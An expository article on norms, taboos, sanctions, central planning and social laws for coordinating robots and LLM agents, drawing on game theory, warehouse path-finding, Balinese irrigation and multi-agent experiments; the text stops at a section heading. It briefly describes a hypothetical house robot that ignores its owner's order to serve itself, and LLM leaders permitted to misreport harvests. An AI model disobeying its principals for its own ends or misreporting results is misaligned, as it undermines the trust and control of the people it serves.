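# Norms, taboos and sanctions as decentralised control of interacting agents, compared with central command and hard constraints

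## Norms, commands and hard constraints: the basic ideas

A norm is a shared rule of behaviour that agents can break and that other agents uphold by reacting to violations. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. Queuing, tipping and paying taxes depend on norms. Computer scientists have borrowed the idea from the social sciences to govern groups of programs and robots.

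The two main alternatives to norms are central command and hard constraints. Under central command, one planner chooses the actions of all agents. A hard constraint is a rule that designers build into the environment or the agent so that the agent cannot break it. The technical term for this is regimentation.

### Two problems in one warehouse

In a large modern warehouse, hundreds or thousands of mobile robots carry stock between the shelves and the packing stations. Suppose two of them, robots A and B, approach each other in an aisle just wide enough for both. Each can keep to its right or its left. If they make the same choice, they pass; otherwise, they block each other and stop. In the table, the first number in each cell is robot A's payoff and the second is robot B's.

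| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination problem. *Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophical paper, gives the same payoffs for two drivers choosing a side of the road. The game has two stable outcomes: both keep right, or both keep left. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. The robots have no reason to cheat, and their only difficulty is settling on one side. Once they have settled, a robot that departs from the pattern mostly hurts itself.

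The second problem has a different structure. Let the two robots belong to rival firms that rent space in the same building. A robot that parks across an aisle while it loads will finish sooner, but it holds up everyone behind it. Score the outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst):

| | B keeps the aisle clear | B blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the aisle clear | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A blocks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

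Whatever B does, A gains 1 by blocking. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B keeps clear, and 1 instead of 0 if B blocks. B faces the same choice, so both block and each gets 1, although each could have had 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example of a mixed-motive problem, in which the agents' interests conflict but all could gain by restraint. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, reserve the term "social norm" for patterns that emerge in mixed-motive problems. Many computer scientists use "norm" more broadly, for any rule that guides agents but that they can violate.

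A firm that owned every robot in the building could avoid the second problem by programming them all to keep clear, but it would still have to solve the first.

### Three ways to run the aisles

A central planner can easily solve the coordination problem by picking a side, or a route and a time slot, for each robot. The mixed-motive problem in the second table is harder to remove, because the planner relies on what the agents report, and the temptation to act selfishly in the aisle can become a temptation to misreport. Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, point out that self-interested agents may misstate their goals if that gets them a better path. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026) treats a similar case, in which agents can lie about what each step costs them, and proposes payments meant to make honesty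 every agent's best policy.

A hard constraint can be built into the layout of a space. Erande and Tiwari (2026), in *TRACS*, describe a simulated warehouse whose parallel aisles run one way in alternating directions. Each robot plans on a map that contains no routes against the traffic, so two robots cannot meet head-on in a one-way aisle. Each chooses its own best route without regard to the others. A scheduler handles the remaining coordination, such as spacing within aisles and the order in which robots enter a junction. Junctions take up only 1 to 2 per cent of the usable floor in a typical warehouse. Dead-end aisles have to stay two-way, so the scheduler admits robots to them in one direction at a time.

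The one-way rule makes robots take detours, which matter most on short trips. With 1,000 robots, the last one arrived at time step 182, compared with 177 for the best rival planners. But the system planned in 43 seconds, while the fastest rival that got every robot to its goal took 78. A restriction like the one-way rule, which is fixed in advance for all agents and leaves each to plan for itself, is called a social law.

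The third option is a norm. For passing in the aisle, each robot can keep right because the others do, so no punishment is needed. Preventing blocking does require a penalty. Suppose the firms agree that a robot caught blocking loses its next turn at the packing station, a loss worth 2. If the others catch it every time, blocking now yields 1 instead of 3 when the other robot keeps clear, and −1 instead of 1 when the other blocks. Keeping clear yields 2 and 0, so it is the better choice in both cases. More generally, with a penalty *s* and a probability *p* of being caught, blocking is the worse choice when *p* × *s* is greater than 1, the gain from blocking. If a robot is caught only one time in four, the same penalty averages 0.5, and blocking is again the better choice.

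Penalties are not the only way a norm can work. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a social norm changes what people prefer to do, provided each of them expects enough of the others to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the resulting game. With the scores used above, it looks like this:

| | B keeps the aisle clear | B blocks |
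|---|---|---|
| A keeps the aisle clear | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| A blocks | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

The mixed-motive problem has become a coordination problem. Keeping clear is now a robot's best choice if it expects the other robot to keep clear, but blocking is still best if it expects the other to block. The encyclopedia's example is an honest community into which a large group of thieves moves. The residents stop expecting honesty from one another and so lose their reason to be honest. A sufficiently large and certain penalty avoids this weakness because it makes keeping clear the better choice whatever the other robot does, but somebody has to watch the aisles and apply it.

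### Who decides, and whether agents can break the rule

Whether a planner or the agent chooses what the agent does next is a separate question from whether the agent is able to break the rule. People who confuse the two may think of central control as rigid and decentralised control as loose. Six ordinary examples show that the answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other.

| Example | Who chooses the agent's actions? | Can the agent break the rule? |
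|---|---|---|
| A dispatcher's order to take aisle 7 | The planner, as long as the agent obeys | Yes, if it is able to refuse |
| A locked gate across aisle 7 | The agent, among the routes left open | No, short of forcing the gate |
| A traffic rule: give way at junctions | The agent | Yes, at the risk of a crash or a penalty |
| A statute with a fine for speeding | The agent | Yes, at a price |
| A taboo on a certain food | The agent | Yes, and the group reacts |
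| A convention of keeping right | The agent | Yes, and it gets in everyone's way |

The gate is rigid, yet no planner tells anyone where to go. The one-way aisles in *TRACS* are rigid in the same sense. An arrow painted on the floor would express the same restriction, but a robot could drive over it, so the rigidity does not come from the content of the rule.

The dispatcher's order is the reverse case, because it comes from the centre but can be disobeyed. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot guide dog whose user orders it forward because the pedestrian light is green. The dog detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. In another example, a house robot's owner asks for a third beer, but the robot is low on battery and goes off to charge instead. The dog disobeys to protect its user and the house robot to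 serve itself, but in both cases the command does not determine what the agent does.

A planner can also make refusal impossible, for instance by driving a machine's motors directly. But the machine then no longer chooses its own actions, so it is not really an agent.

The strength of a hard constraint depends on the agent it applies to. The standard illustration contrasts a train that passengers can board without a ticket, at the risk of an inspection, with a metro station that has ticket barriers. Balke, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Norms in MAS*, a survey chapter on norms in multi-agent systems, object that the barrier does not make the violation impossible, since a passenger could break it and travel free. A constraint can be practically absolute for a robot whose map has no backward route, but only a strong discouragement for a person able to break the barrier. A constraint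 that does hold also holds in emergencies. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the driver who has good reason to exceed the speed limit as a case that regimentation cannot accommodate.

### Obligations, laws, conventions and taboos

Most norms have a conditional form. Balke and colleagues quote a formula from the social sciences: an individual of kind F in group G ought to perform task T in situation C. For example, an unloaded robot (F) in the warehouse (G) ought to give way (T) when it meets a loaded one at a junction (C).

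A norm of this kind, which requires an act, is an obligation, as is the norm of paying for what one buys. A prohibition forbids an act, such as boarding a train without a ticket. The difference matters for hard constraints because a barrier can stop people from boarding but can't make them pay. As Balke and colleagues observe, an agent that makes its own decisions usually needs an incentive to perform an act.

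A permission makes an act allowable, as when a visitor's pass lets its holder into a building. Being allowed to do something is different from being able to do it, and from having the authority to make it valid. For example, a priest may lack his church's permission to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If he marries them without that promise, he faces a reprimand, but the marriage is valid.

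A sanction is a penalty or reward that others attach to an act because of a norm, though the word usually means a penalty, such as a parking fine. A penalty that is too small will not deter people, and one that is too harsh would disrupt the society that the rule is meant to help. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of executing people for walking on the grass.

A law is a norm that an authority makes, writes down, publishes and enforces with formal sanctions, such as a fine for exceeding a 50 km/h speed limit. Unwritten social norms have informal sanctions, ranging from gossip to ostracism, though *The Rules We Live By* adds that some social norms have no enforcement at all.

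A convention, such as driving on the right, is one of several workable ways of acting, which everyone follows because the others do. Philosophers disagree about whether breaking a convention must bring a sanction. David Lewis's still influential 1969 account bases the definition on each person's preference to conform as long as the others do. The definition doesn't require sanctions, but Lewis expected reproach to follow a breach because the offender acts against everyone's preferences, including their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises Margaret Gilbert's reply that even if reproach tends to follow, it doesn't have to, since rational agents could share a convention and never reproach anyone for departing from it.

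Gilbert's point seems correct for robots that merely keep to the right, and it is a good reason to distinguish conventions from norms. A convention also becomes a norm when others begin to react to breaches, but we have to test expectations and reactions to tell when that has happened. A convention can also become a law. Driving on the left in Britain, for example, was an informal practice before it was legislated.

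A taboo is a flat prohibition that a group upholds without weighing costs and benefits, and often without knowing a reason. Most people in Britain will not eat horse, although no statute forbids it, and the reasons they give would often apply to cattle too. Taboos, like other unwritten prohibitions such as the one on staring at strangers, are hard for newcomers to learn. Newcomers rarely see anyone commit the forbidden act and cannot tell from its absence alone whether people avoid it because of a rule or for some other reason, so they tend to discover the rule by breaking it.

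### What "decentralised" can refer to

Even when every agent chooses its own actions, some of the work behind a norm, such as making the rule, may be done centrally. An authority such as a parliament can issue the rule, or it can grow out of shared beliefs about how to handle a situation, without an author.

The next steps are to detect violations and judge them. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) classifies computer systems by who watches for violations: the agents taking part in an interaction, other agents observing it, or a single institution. A camera can record a taxi travelling at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, but someone still has to judge whether the sick passenger in the back excuses the speeding.

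Punishing a violation is a separate task from detecting it. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes enforcement by institutions, by other members of the society and by the agent on itself. People enforce norms on themselves partly through guilt. In the technical literature, enforcement means detecting violations and sanctioning them after the act, while regimentation means preventing the act.

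Real systems mix these arrangements. With a speed limit, a legislature writes the rule, each driver chooses a speed, police and cameras detect offences, a court hears disputes and the state collects the fine. Passengers and neighbours also show disapproval. In the warehouse described in *TRACS*, the designers fix the direction of the aisles, the robots choose their routes independently, and one scheduler decides which robot enters the junction first.

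## What central command requires and where it works

A planner that controls every robot in a warehouse works in a cycle. It collects each robot's position, load and destination, then searches for moves that bring all the robots closer to their goals without a collision. It sends each robot its orders and checks whether the robots carried them out. If one stalls or arrives late, the planner has to start again from the new positions.

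### Searching for a joint plan

Suppose each robot can move in one of four directions or wait, so it has 5 possible moves at each step. Two robots have 5 × 5 = 25 joint moves, and ten robots have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. Looking two steps ahead squares that number, giving about 95 trillion. If the ten robots chose separately, each would compare only its own 5 moves at each step, for a total of 50.

Practical planners avoid going through the whole list. Some plan the robots one after another, treating those already planned as moving obstacles. Others plan each path as if the robot were alone, then repair the collisions. These shortcuts make large fleets manageable, but planning one robot at a time can miss the best joint plan, and sometimes it finds no plan even though one exists.

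Each robot also has to follow its orders exactly and on time, because they are valid only as long as the other robots keep to theirs. Suppose the planner tells robot A to enter a junction at step 7 because robot B will leave it at step 6. If B's wheels slip and it leaves a step late, A's order leads to a collision. If A waits instead, robot C, which was due to take A's place at step 7, has to wait too. Even a robot that spots a quicker route can spoil the plan by taking it.

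Small failures add up as the number of robots grows. If each robot carries out its order on time in 99 per cent of steps, independently of the others, ten robots all do so in about 90 per cent of steps. With a hundred robots, this falls to 37 per cent, so the planner has to repair the plan in nearly two steps out of three. It can leave gaps between the robots to absorb small delays, but this slows the robots down.

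A firm that runs its own warehouse is well placed to meet these demands. It owns the robots, they report their positions constantly, and they have no goals of their own that would lead them to disobey.

### When the agents cannot report what they see

Some agents, such as two robots searching a collapsed building without a radio link, lose contact with the planner while they work. The planner can still prepare each robot beforehand with a policy, a complete set of instructions for what to do after anything the robot might observe.

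The number of possible policies is enormous even in a tiny example. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions, each to go on or turn back, and between one decision and the next it observes whether a passage is open or blocked. By the tenth decision it could have seen any of 512 sequences of observations, and over all ten decisions there are 1,023 possible sequences. A policy has to give an action for each, so one robot has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, a number with 308 digits, and the planner has to find the best pair of policies for two robots.

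Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved how hard this kind of problem is. Their result is best known from a journal version of 2002. They compared three situations, each with a fixed number of steps:

- If a single decision-maker always sees the full state of the world, it can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.
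- If a single decision-maker sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case.
- If two or more agents each see a different part, the problem is NEXP-complete. No polynomial-time method can exist, and the worst case probably takes doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a huge square grid can be covered with patterned tiles so that all neighbouring tiles match. In the planning version, each agent sees one randomly chosen square of the grid and names a tile for it. The agents avoid a penalty only if their two tiles could belong to the same correct tiling. Since neither knows which square the other has seen, they can be sure of success only if they worked out a tiling of the whole grid beforehand.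 The squares' coordinates are revealed one binary digit at a time, so a grid with more than a million squares needs only 40 steps.

The third situation is so hard because the agents cannot pool their observations while they act. A central planner writes the policies in all three situations, so the theorem does not prove that central command is impractical. If the two robots could report everything they saw at every step without penalty, the planner would again have a single decision-maker's problem. That problem can still be large, since ten robots on a floor of 100 squares have up to 100¹⁰ combinations of positions.

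The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer a planner in constant contact with its agents over one that tries to write perfect instructions in advance. It concerns the best possible policies in the worst case, and a good enough policy may be much easier to find. For example, if both robots keep to the right, they both get down the aisle, even though neither takes account of what the other has seen.

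### Knowledge that does not reach the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a different difficulty in his 1945 article *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that finding the best use of a society's resources would be a matter of calculation if a planner had all the relevant facts, but nobody has them all. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle this week or which cargo ship is about to leave half empty. The person on the spot knows it, but it may be out of date before it reaches a central office. Statistics don't solve the problem, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in the details that matter.

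Hayek's alternative was the price system. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users all over the world use less tin. They don't need to know why the price rose. Each combines that one number with their own knowledge of where they can do without tin.

One reply is that computation and communication have improved. The economist Oskar Lange made this reply in a 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*, which described the market as a slow computing device from before the electronic age. The reply largely succeeds for warehouse robots, because position, load and battery level are easy to measure and a robot can send them many times a second.

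The reply is less convincing where people cannot put what they know into words, or notice it only when they are about to act. Faster computers also don't stop agents from misreporting when they gain from it, as with the self-interested robots in the previous section. So the force of Hayek's objection depends on the kind of knowledge involved.

Hayek was defending prices, but part of his argument also applies to norms: an agent that makes its own decisions can act on what it sees without first reporting it. Most norms don't convey changing conditions as prices do. A rule against blocking the aisle, for example, is the same on a quiet day as on a busy one.

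### Orders compared with a price on the act

Even a planner that lacks local knowledge can sometimes do better by giving orders than by setting prices. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when this is the case. His comparison also applies to penalties if agents treat a penalty as the price of an act.

In the warehouse shared by rival firms, the landlord wants one firm to keep some of its robot trips out of the main aisle during the busiest hour. Each trip removed helps the other users, but by *b* less than the one before, because the aisle is already emptier. Each removal also costs the firm *c* more than the one before, because it gives up its least useful trips first. The landlord knows *b* and *c*, but the firm's cost per trip may be higher or lower than expected by an amount θ (theta), which only the firm knows.

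The landlord can order the firm to remove a fixed number of trips, *q*, chosen so that the benefit of removing the last one equals the expected cost of removing it. Alternatively, the landlord can charge a fee equal to that expected cost for every trip the firm makes in the aisle. The firm will then remove trips until removing another would cost more than the fee. If its costs are θ higher than expected, it removes only *q* − θ/*c* trips.

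The fee has one advantage and one disadvantage. The firm removes fewer trips when that is expensive and more when it is cheap, which saves cost. But the landlord no longer controls how crowded the aisle gets. Adding the two effects gives the net gain from using the fee instead of the order:

θ²/*c* − (*b* + *c*)θ²/(2*c*²) = θ²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²)

The landlord doesn't know θ, but can replace θ² with its average, the variance of the firm's costs. Whether the order or the fee is better then depends only on the sign of *c* − *b*. The order is better when *b* is larger, which means that the benefit of removing another trip changes faster than the cost, and the fee is better when *c* is larger.

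Suppose the landlord expects 10 to be the best number of trips to remove, with the tenth bringing a benefit of 20 at an expected cost of 20. Let *c* be 1, and let the firm's cost per trip be 4 higher or 4 lower than expected, with equal probability. With a fee of 20, the firm removes 6 trips if its costs are high and 14 if they are low, while under the order it removes 10 in either case.

| | Change in benefit per trip (*b*) | Gain from the fee over the order |
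|---|---|---|
| An aisle that jams once a few too many robots enter | 4 | −24 |
| An aisle where each extra robot adds about the same delay | 0.25 | +6 |

In the first aisle, removing only 6 trips does a lot of damage, and removing 14 brings little more benefit than removing 10. The landlord should therefore give an order rather than charge a fee, even though it knows less about the firm's costs than the firm does. The formula assumes that the firm obeys the order or pays the fee in full. It also leaves out the case where the landlord learns the firm's true costs in time to adjust the order, which could work better than either a fixed order or a fee.

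### Rice and water in Bali

In a well-known case from Bali, a central programme displaced local coordination among rice farmers. Farmers there who share a source of water form an association called a subak. When neighbouring subaks flood their fields at different times, demand for water is spread out, but pests can move from one growing crop to the next. Planting and leaving the fields fallow together starves the pests, but then everybody needs water at once.

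Traditionally, networks of water temples handled this trade-off. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017) describes how elected leaders of the subaks meet at regional temples every year to coordinate planting. The farmers also send members to a main temple beside a volcanic lake to make offerings and receive guidance on when to start. The subaks fine members who steal water or miss work assignments, and in serious cases can cut off a member's water or expel them.

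The Green Revolution, a drive to raise harvests with new crop varieties, fertiliser and pesticides, spread through Indonesia in the early 1970s. On Bali it replaced the temple schedules with continuous cropping, which required farmers to replant immediately after each harvest. Ludwig and Poliseli (2018), in *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge*, summarise what the anthropologist Stephen Lansing found there. Water ran short, and pests destroyed crops. The brown planthopper, an insect, ravaged the first new rice variety. Farmers switched to a second that resisted it, but a virus attacked that variety, and a fungus attacked the third.

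Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer later built a computer simulation of 172 subaks along two rivers, using data on rainfall, water demand and the spread of pests. Water shortage was worst when all the subaks followed one schedule, and pest damage was worst when each followed its own. The temples' actual arrangement, which grouped the subaks into 14 schedules, kept water shortage to a minimum and pest damage fairly low in the simulation. The US National Science Foundation, which paid for the work, adds in its *SBE Nuggets* that Lansing had tried to explain the temples' role to development officials, who went ahead with their plan anyway.

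This is good evidence that a central authority can do damage by overriding arrangements it doesn't understand, but weaker evidence against central scheduling itself. The government gave everyone the same instruction instead of trying to work out a timetable for each subak, and the result was close to the simulation's 172 separate schedules. A planner that ordered the subaks into the temples' 14 groups would have done as well in the simulation as the temples did. The farmers also changed their rice varieties and pesticide use at the same time as their schedules, so we can't tell from the outbreaks in the fields how much damage the new timing did by itself.

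Scholars also disagree about how decentralised the old system was. Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, objects that Lansing leaves out the role of lords and rulers in irrigation, and notes that other critics doubt whether the temples aimed at pest control at all. Lansing and Thurner (2017), in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*, present a model in which local adaptations are enough to bring the whole system close to its best state. The model shows that the pattern could have arisen without a ruler, but Brooks and colleagues point out gaps in the written and archaeological record that make it harder to settle whether it did.

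### Teams of LLM agents with a shared goal

Experiments on LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions, allow a more controlled comparison. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams, using nine models from three companies. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent divided up the task, tracked the others' progress and combined their results. In decentralised teams, all the agents exchanged messages and tried to reach agreement. Every arrangement had the same computing budget.

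The members of these teams all worked towards the same result, so none had a reason to cheat or misreport. The experiment therefore tests how well each structure handles information, but not how well it handles conflicts of interest. The coordinator also had less control than a planner under full central command, because the other agents chose their own steps within the parts it gave them.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Relative change, centralised team | Relative change, decentralised team |
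|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The type of task mattered far more than the choice between the two structures. Financial analysis divides naturally among agents. One can read the news and regulations, another can review company filings, and a third can examine operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. With this arrangement, the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

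The Minecraft tasks involve crafting objects in the video game through steps that depend on one another. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the materials, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the agents' messages used up computing budget they needed for reasoning.

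Teams without a coordinator were better at browsing the web, where it helps to search in many directions at once, but teams with one were better at containing mistakes. On one measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, centralised teams scored 4.4, decentralised teams 7.8, and teams whose members did not communicate 17.2, but this measure did not predict success once the researchers controlled for the teams' other features.

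Teams may also become less useful as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded in more than about 45 per cent of cases. They used models from 2025 and earlier, and stronger models will pass that level on more tasks.

A coordinator can also become a bottleneck. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) told LLM agents to send all requests for changes to one another's files through an administrator, who was then unavailable. The agents helped one another less and completed fewer tasks, while the share of help that harmed others stayed about the same.

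### Leaders in a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulated commons in which LLM agents have conflicting interests. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining stock doubles each month, up to 100 tons. If it falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good.

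The five agents can each take 10 tons a month forever, 50 tons in total, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tons instead, the stock is 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents try to take 60 tons and empty the lake. They have then caught 160 tons, compared with the 600 tons they could have caught in a year. Yet any one agent gains by taking a little more, since it keeps the extra fish and shares the loss with the other four.

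In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added leaders to a version of this game with eight or twenty agents, up to six rounds and a growth rate that varied at random. Before each round, four candidates proposed policies for managing the resource and the other agents voted. The candidates were instructed to be altruistic, prosocial (concerned with the group's gain), individualistic or competitive. The winner led the discussion and reported on the harvest, and could misreport it. Every agent still decided for itself how much to take.

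Across three language models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 per cent more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted 128.6 per cent longer. The detailed results for eight agents running on the model GPT-4o, with instructions to be truthful, show how much depended on the leader:

| Group | Total harvest | Rounds survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 |
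| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 |

Groups did better under a permanent leader with good aims than under elections. But elections protected them from being stuck with a bad leader, since the agents mostly voted for prosocial and altruistic candidates.

Part of the gain from elections may come from the candidates' own restraint rather than from leadership. Half of the agents in those eight-member groups were candidates, and the altruistic and prosocial ones took small catches whether or not they won. The leaderless groups had no such members. The permanent prosocial leader is better evidence that guidance helps, because only one of the eight agents differed from the leaderless group, and that agent's restraint can hardly explain the difference in results. The competitive leader is weaker evidence about the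 effect of bad guidance, because its own catch was about 35 units a round, when the whole group could safely take about 50.

None of these leaders could command anyone. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write laws as short computer programs, which took effect automatically if a majority approved them. A law could limit catches, move savings from one agent to another or expel a member, and any agent that could not cover its basic needs starved. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

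Rehm also tested a lake that shrank until its catch could no longer feed all five agents. With majority voting, only 2.5 per cent of groups avoided starvation. The agents often proposed expelling a member so that the rest could live, but they passed just 3.4 per cent of these proposals. When Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, every expulsion law passed, but still only 15 per cent of groups avoided starvation, an improvement that could be due to chance. Groups that kept majority voting did better, at 27.5 per cent, when the agents had more opportunity to reason before they proposed laws and voted. They did equally well when they started with a reserve of 100 units, and nearly all of the successful ones kept all five members by sharing the reserve.

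## Rules set in advance that leave agents free to plan

A designer who cannot direct agents while they work can still restrict their actions beforehand. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed such restrictions, called social laws, as a middle way between two extremes.

At one extreme, a single programmer works out what every robot will do. This was unrealistic for Gofer, a Stanford University project to put about a hundred mobile robots in one building, because different members of the department were going to program them. The programmer would also have to revise all the programs whenever a robot joined or left. At the other extreme, people program their robots however they like, and the robots settle each encounter as it happens by negotiating or appealing to a central controller. If there are many robots, they might have to negotiate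 at every step, or their requests might overwhelm the controller.

A rule that all robots keep to the right prevents head-on collisions without negotiation or a controller. Each programmer loses some possible plans but knows that everyone else's robots will keep to the right. The theorems that follow assume that everyone obeys.

### Three traffic laws for a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out the idea for robots on an *n*-by-*n* grid. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is, and two robots collide if they occupy the same square. The robots receive target squares at unpredictable times. Moving from rest takes a robot *c* times as much time and energy as continuing to move.

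Under Traffic Law 1, every robot follows the same fixed path, which snakes through all the squares and returns to its start. The robots all move one square at every step, so they stay the same distance apart along the path and cannot collide, even though they have no sensors. But on a 100 by 100 grid, a robot whose target is the square just behind it has to travel 9,999 squares to get there, and on an *n* by *n* grid this worst case grows in proportion to *n*². The robots also have nothing to decide, so the law amounts to the single programmer's solution.

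Traffic Law 2 gives the robots more freedom, but each robot must be able to detect others on the squares around it, and the number of robots, *m*, can grow no faster than √*n*. The law marks out a coarse grid of main roads, which divide the floor into blocks 2*m* squares wide. Every road is one-way, and neighbouring roads run in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it enters a block.

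Inside the block, the robot follows the bottom row, waits for a little over 2*n* steps and then travels to the opposite corner in exactly 4*m* − 2 steps, passing through its target on the way. Since every robot takes the same number of steps, one that set out earlier is always closer to the corner than one that set out later, so the two cannot meet. Under this law, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most *t* + 2*n* + o(*n*) steps. The o(*n*) term covers delays that become negligible compared with *n* as the grid grows.

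Most of the extra time comes from the wait inside the block. The wait saves energy because a robot can switch off while it waits, whereas each restart uses extra energy. If restarts use little energy, designers can drop the wait, and a trip takes about *c* × *t* steps. With *c* = 1.5, a trip of 100 steps takes about 150 instead of 300. Shoham and Tennenholtz remark that robots able to accelerate quickly might be more valuable than a sophisticated communication system.

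Traffic Law 5 works for many more robots, up to *n* − 1, and again they need no sensors. The robots all go round a loop. They travel from the bottom right to the top left corner, moving only up or left, in whatever order they choose. They then follow the top row to the right and come down the right-hand column to start again. Whichever route they choose to the top left, each square is a fixed number of moves from the start, so two robots that started at different times can never be on the same square at the same time.

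A lap takes 4*n* − 4 steps, and a robot can pass through any square on the way, so it can reach any target within 4*n* steps from the start of the loop. A robot that receives a target partway round may have to finish its lap first, and one with several targets may need several laps, because it cannot turn back.

The comparison below is for a 100 by 100 grid and omits lower-order terms. The figure for Traffic Law 5 applies to a robot at the start of the loop.

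| | Sensing needed | Number of robots | A trip of 10 steps alone | A trip of 100 steps alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Law 1 | None | Fewer than 100 | Up to 9,999 | Up to 9,999 |
| Traffic Law 2 | Neighbouring squares | About 10 | Up to 210 | Up to 300 |
| Traffic Law 5 | None | Fewer than 100 | Up to 400 | Up to 400 |

The omitted terms matter on a grid of this size. With ten robots, crossing a block under Traffic Law 2 takes 38 steps, and queues at junctions add more. But all three laws avoid the search through the robots' joint moves that a central planner has to do.

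### Finding and checking a law

Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (*a*, φ), where *a* is an action and φ (phi) is the condition under which the law forbids it. For example, one pair in Traffic Law 2 forbids entering a junction if another robot reached it first. Each action appears in at most one pair, so its condition has to cover every situation in which the law forbids the action.

To judge a law, the designer lists the states that agents may need to reach, such as being at a particular shelf. A law is useful if an agent in any of these states has a lawful plan that will get it to any other, whatever lawful actions the other agents take.

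A stricter law makes agents more predictable to one another but leaves each with fewer actions to plan with. If a robot waiting at a junction may move off at any moment, no other robot can plan a crossing that is sure to be safe. If the law forbids all movement, the robots avoid collisions but cannot reach their destinations. Moses and Tennenholtz, in *Artificial Social Systems*, call the search for a balance the golden mean problem. They add that a law may also deliberately prevent agents from achieving some goals, such as getting on a bus without queuing.

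Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof constructs cases in which an action works only if the law forbids its opposite. Choosing what to forbid then amounts to solving a logical puzzle in which each statement must be true or false.

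Designers can tolerate a slow search for a law because they do it only once, before the agents start work. Moses and Tennenholtz point out that designers can also proceed by trial and error, since a computer can quickly check a proposed law together with the agents' plans. The search becomes easy when an agent's state consists of a few separate components, such as a robot's position, direction and arm, and only a few laws affect each component.

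Checking is more complicated if actions can fail, for instance because a wheel slips. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, developed a measure for such cases. They first calculate the reward each agent could expect if the others did nothing. Then they calculate what it could expect if all the agents followed plans made on that assumption, in the combination that is worst for it. The smallest share of its original reward that any agent keeps is called α (alpha). If α is 0.9, every agent can plan as if it were alone and still expect at least 90 per cent of the reward it would get alone.

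In the smallest example, two robots at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid have to swap places. Without a law, neither can be sure of avoiding a crash. If the law allows only clockwise moves, both arrive, so α is 1. On longer grids with a similar rule, α stayed at 1 when moves never failed and was lower when they could fail.

A law that prevents accidents can still leave agents worse off overall. Fernandez and colleagues also tried a law that made robots move slowly, which prevented slips but doubled the cost of each step. When fast moves failed 20 or 40 per cent of the time, the law was worthwhile for robots travelling in opposite directions in neighbouring lanes. For robots swapping corners clockwise, it was worthwhile on short grids but not on long ones.

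### Laws with few restrictions and laws that are easy to follow

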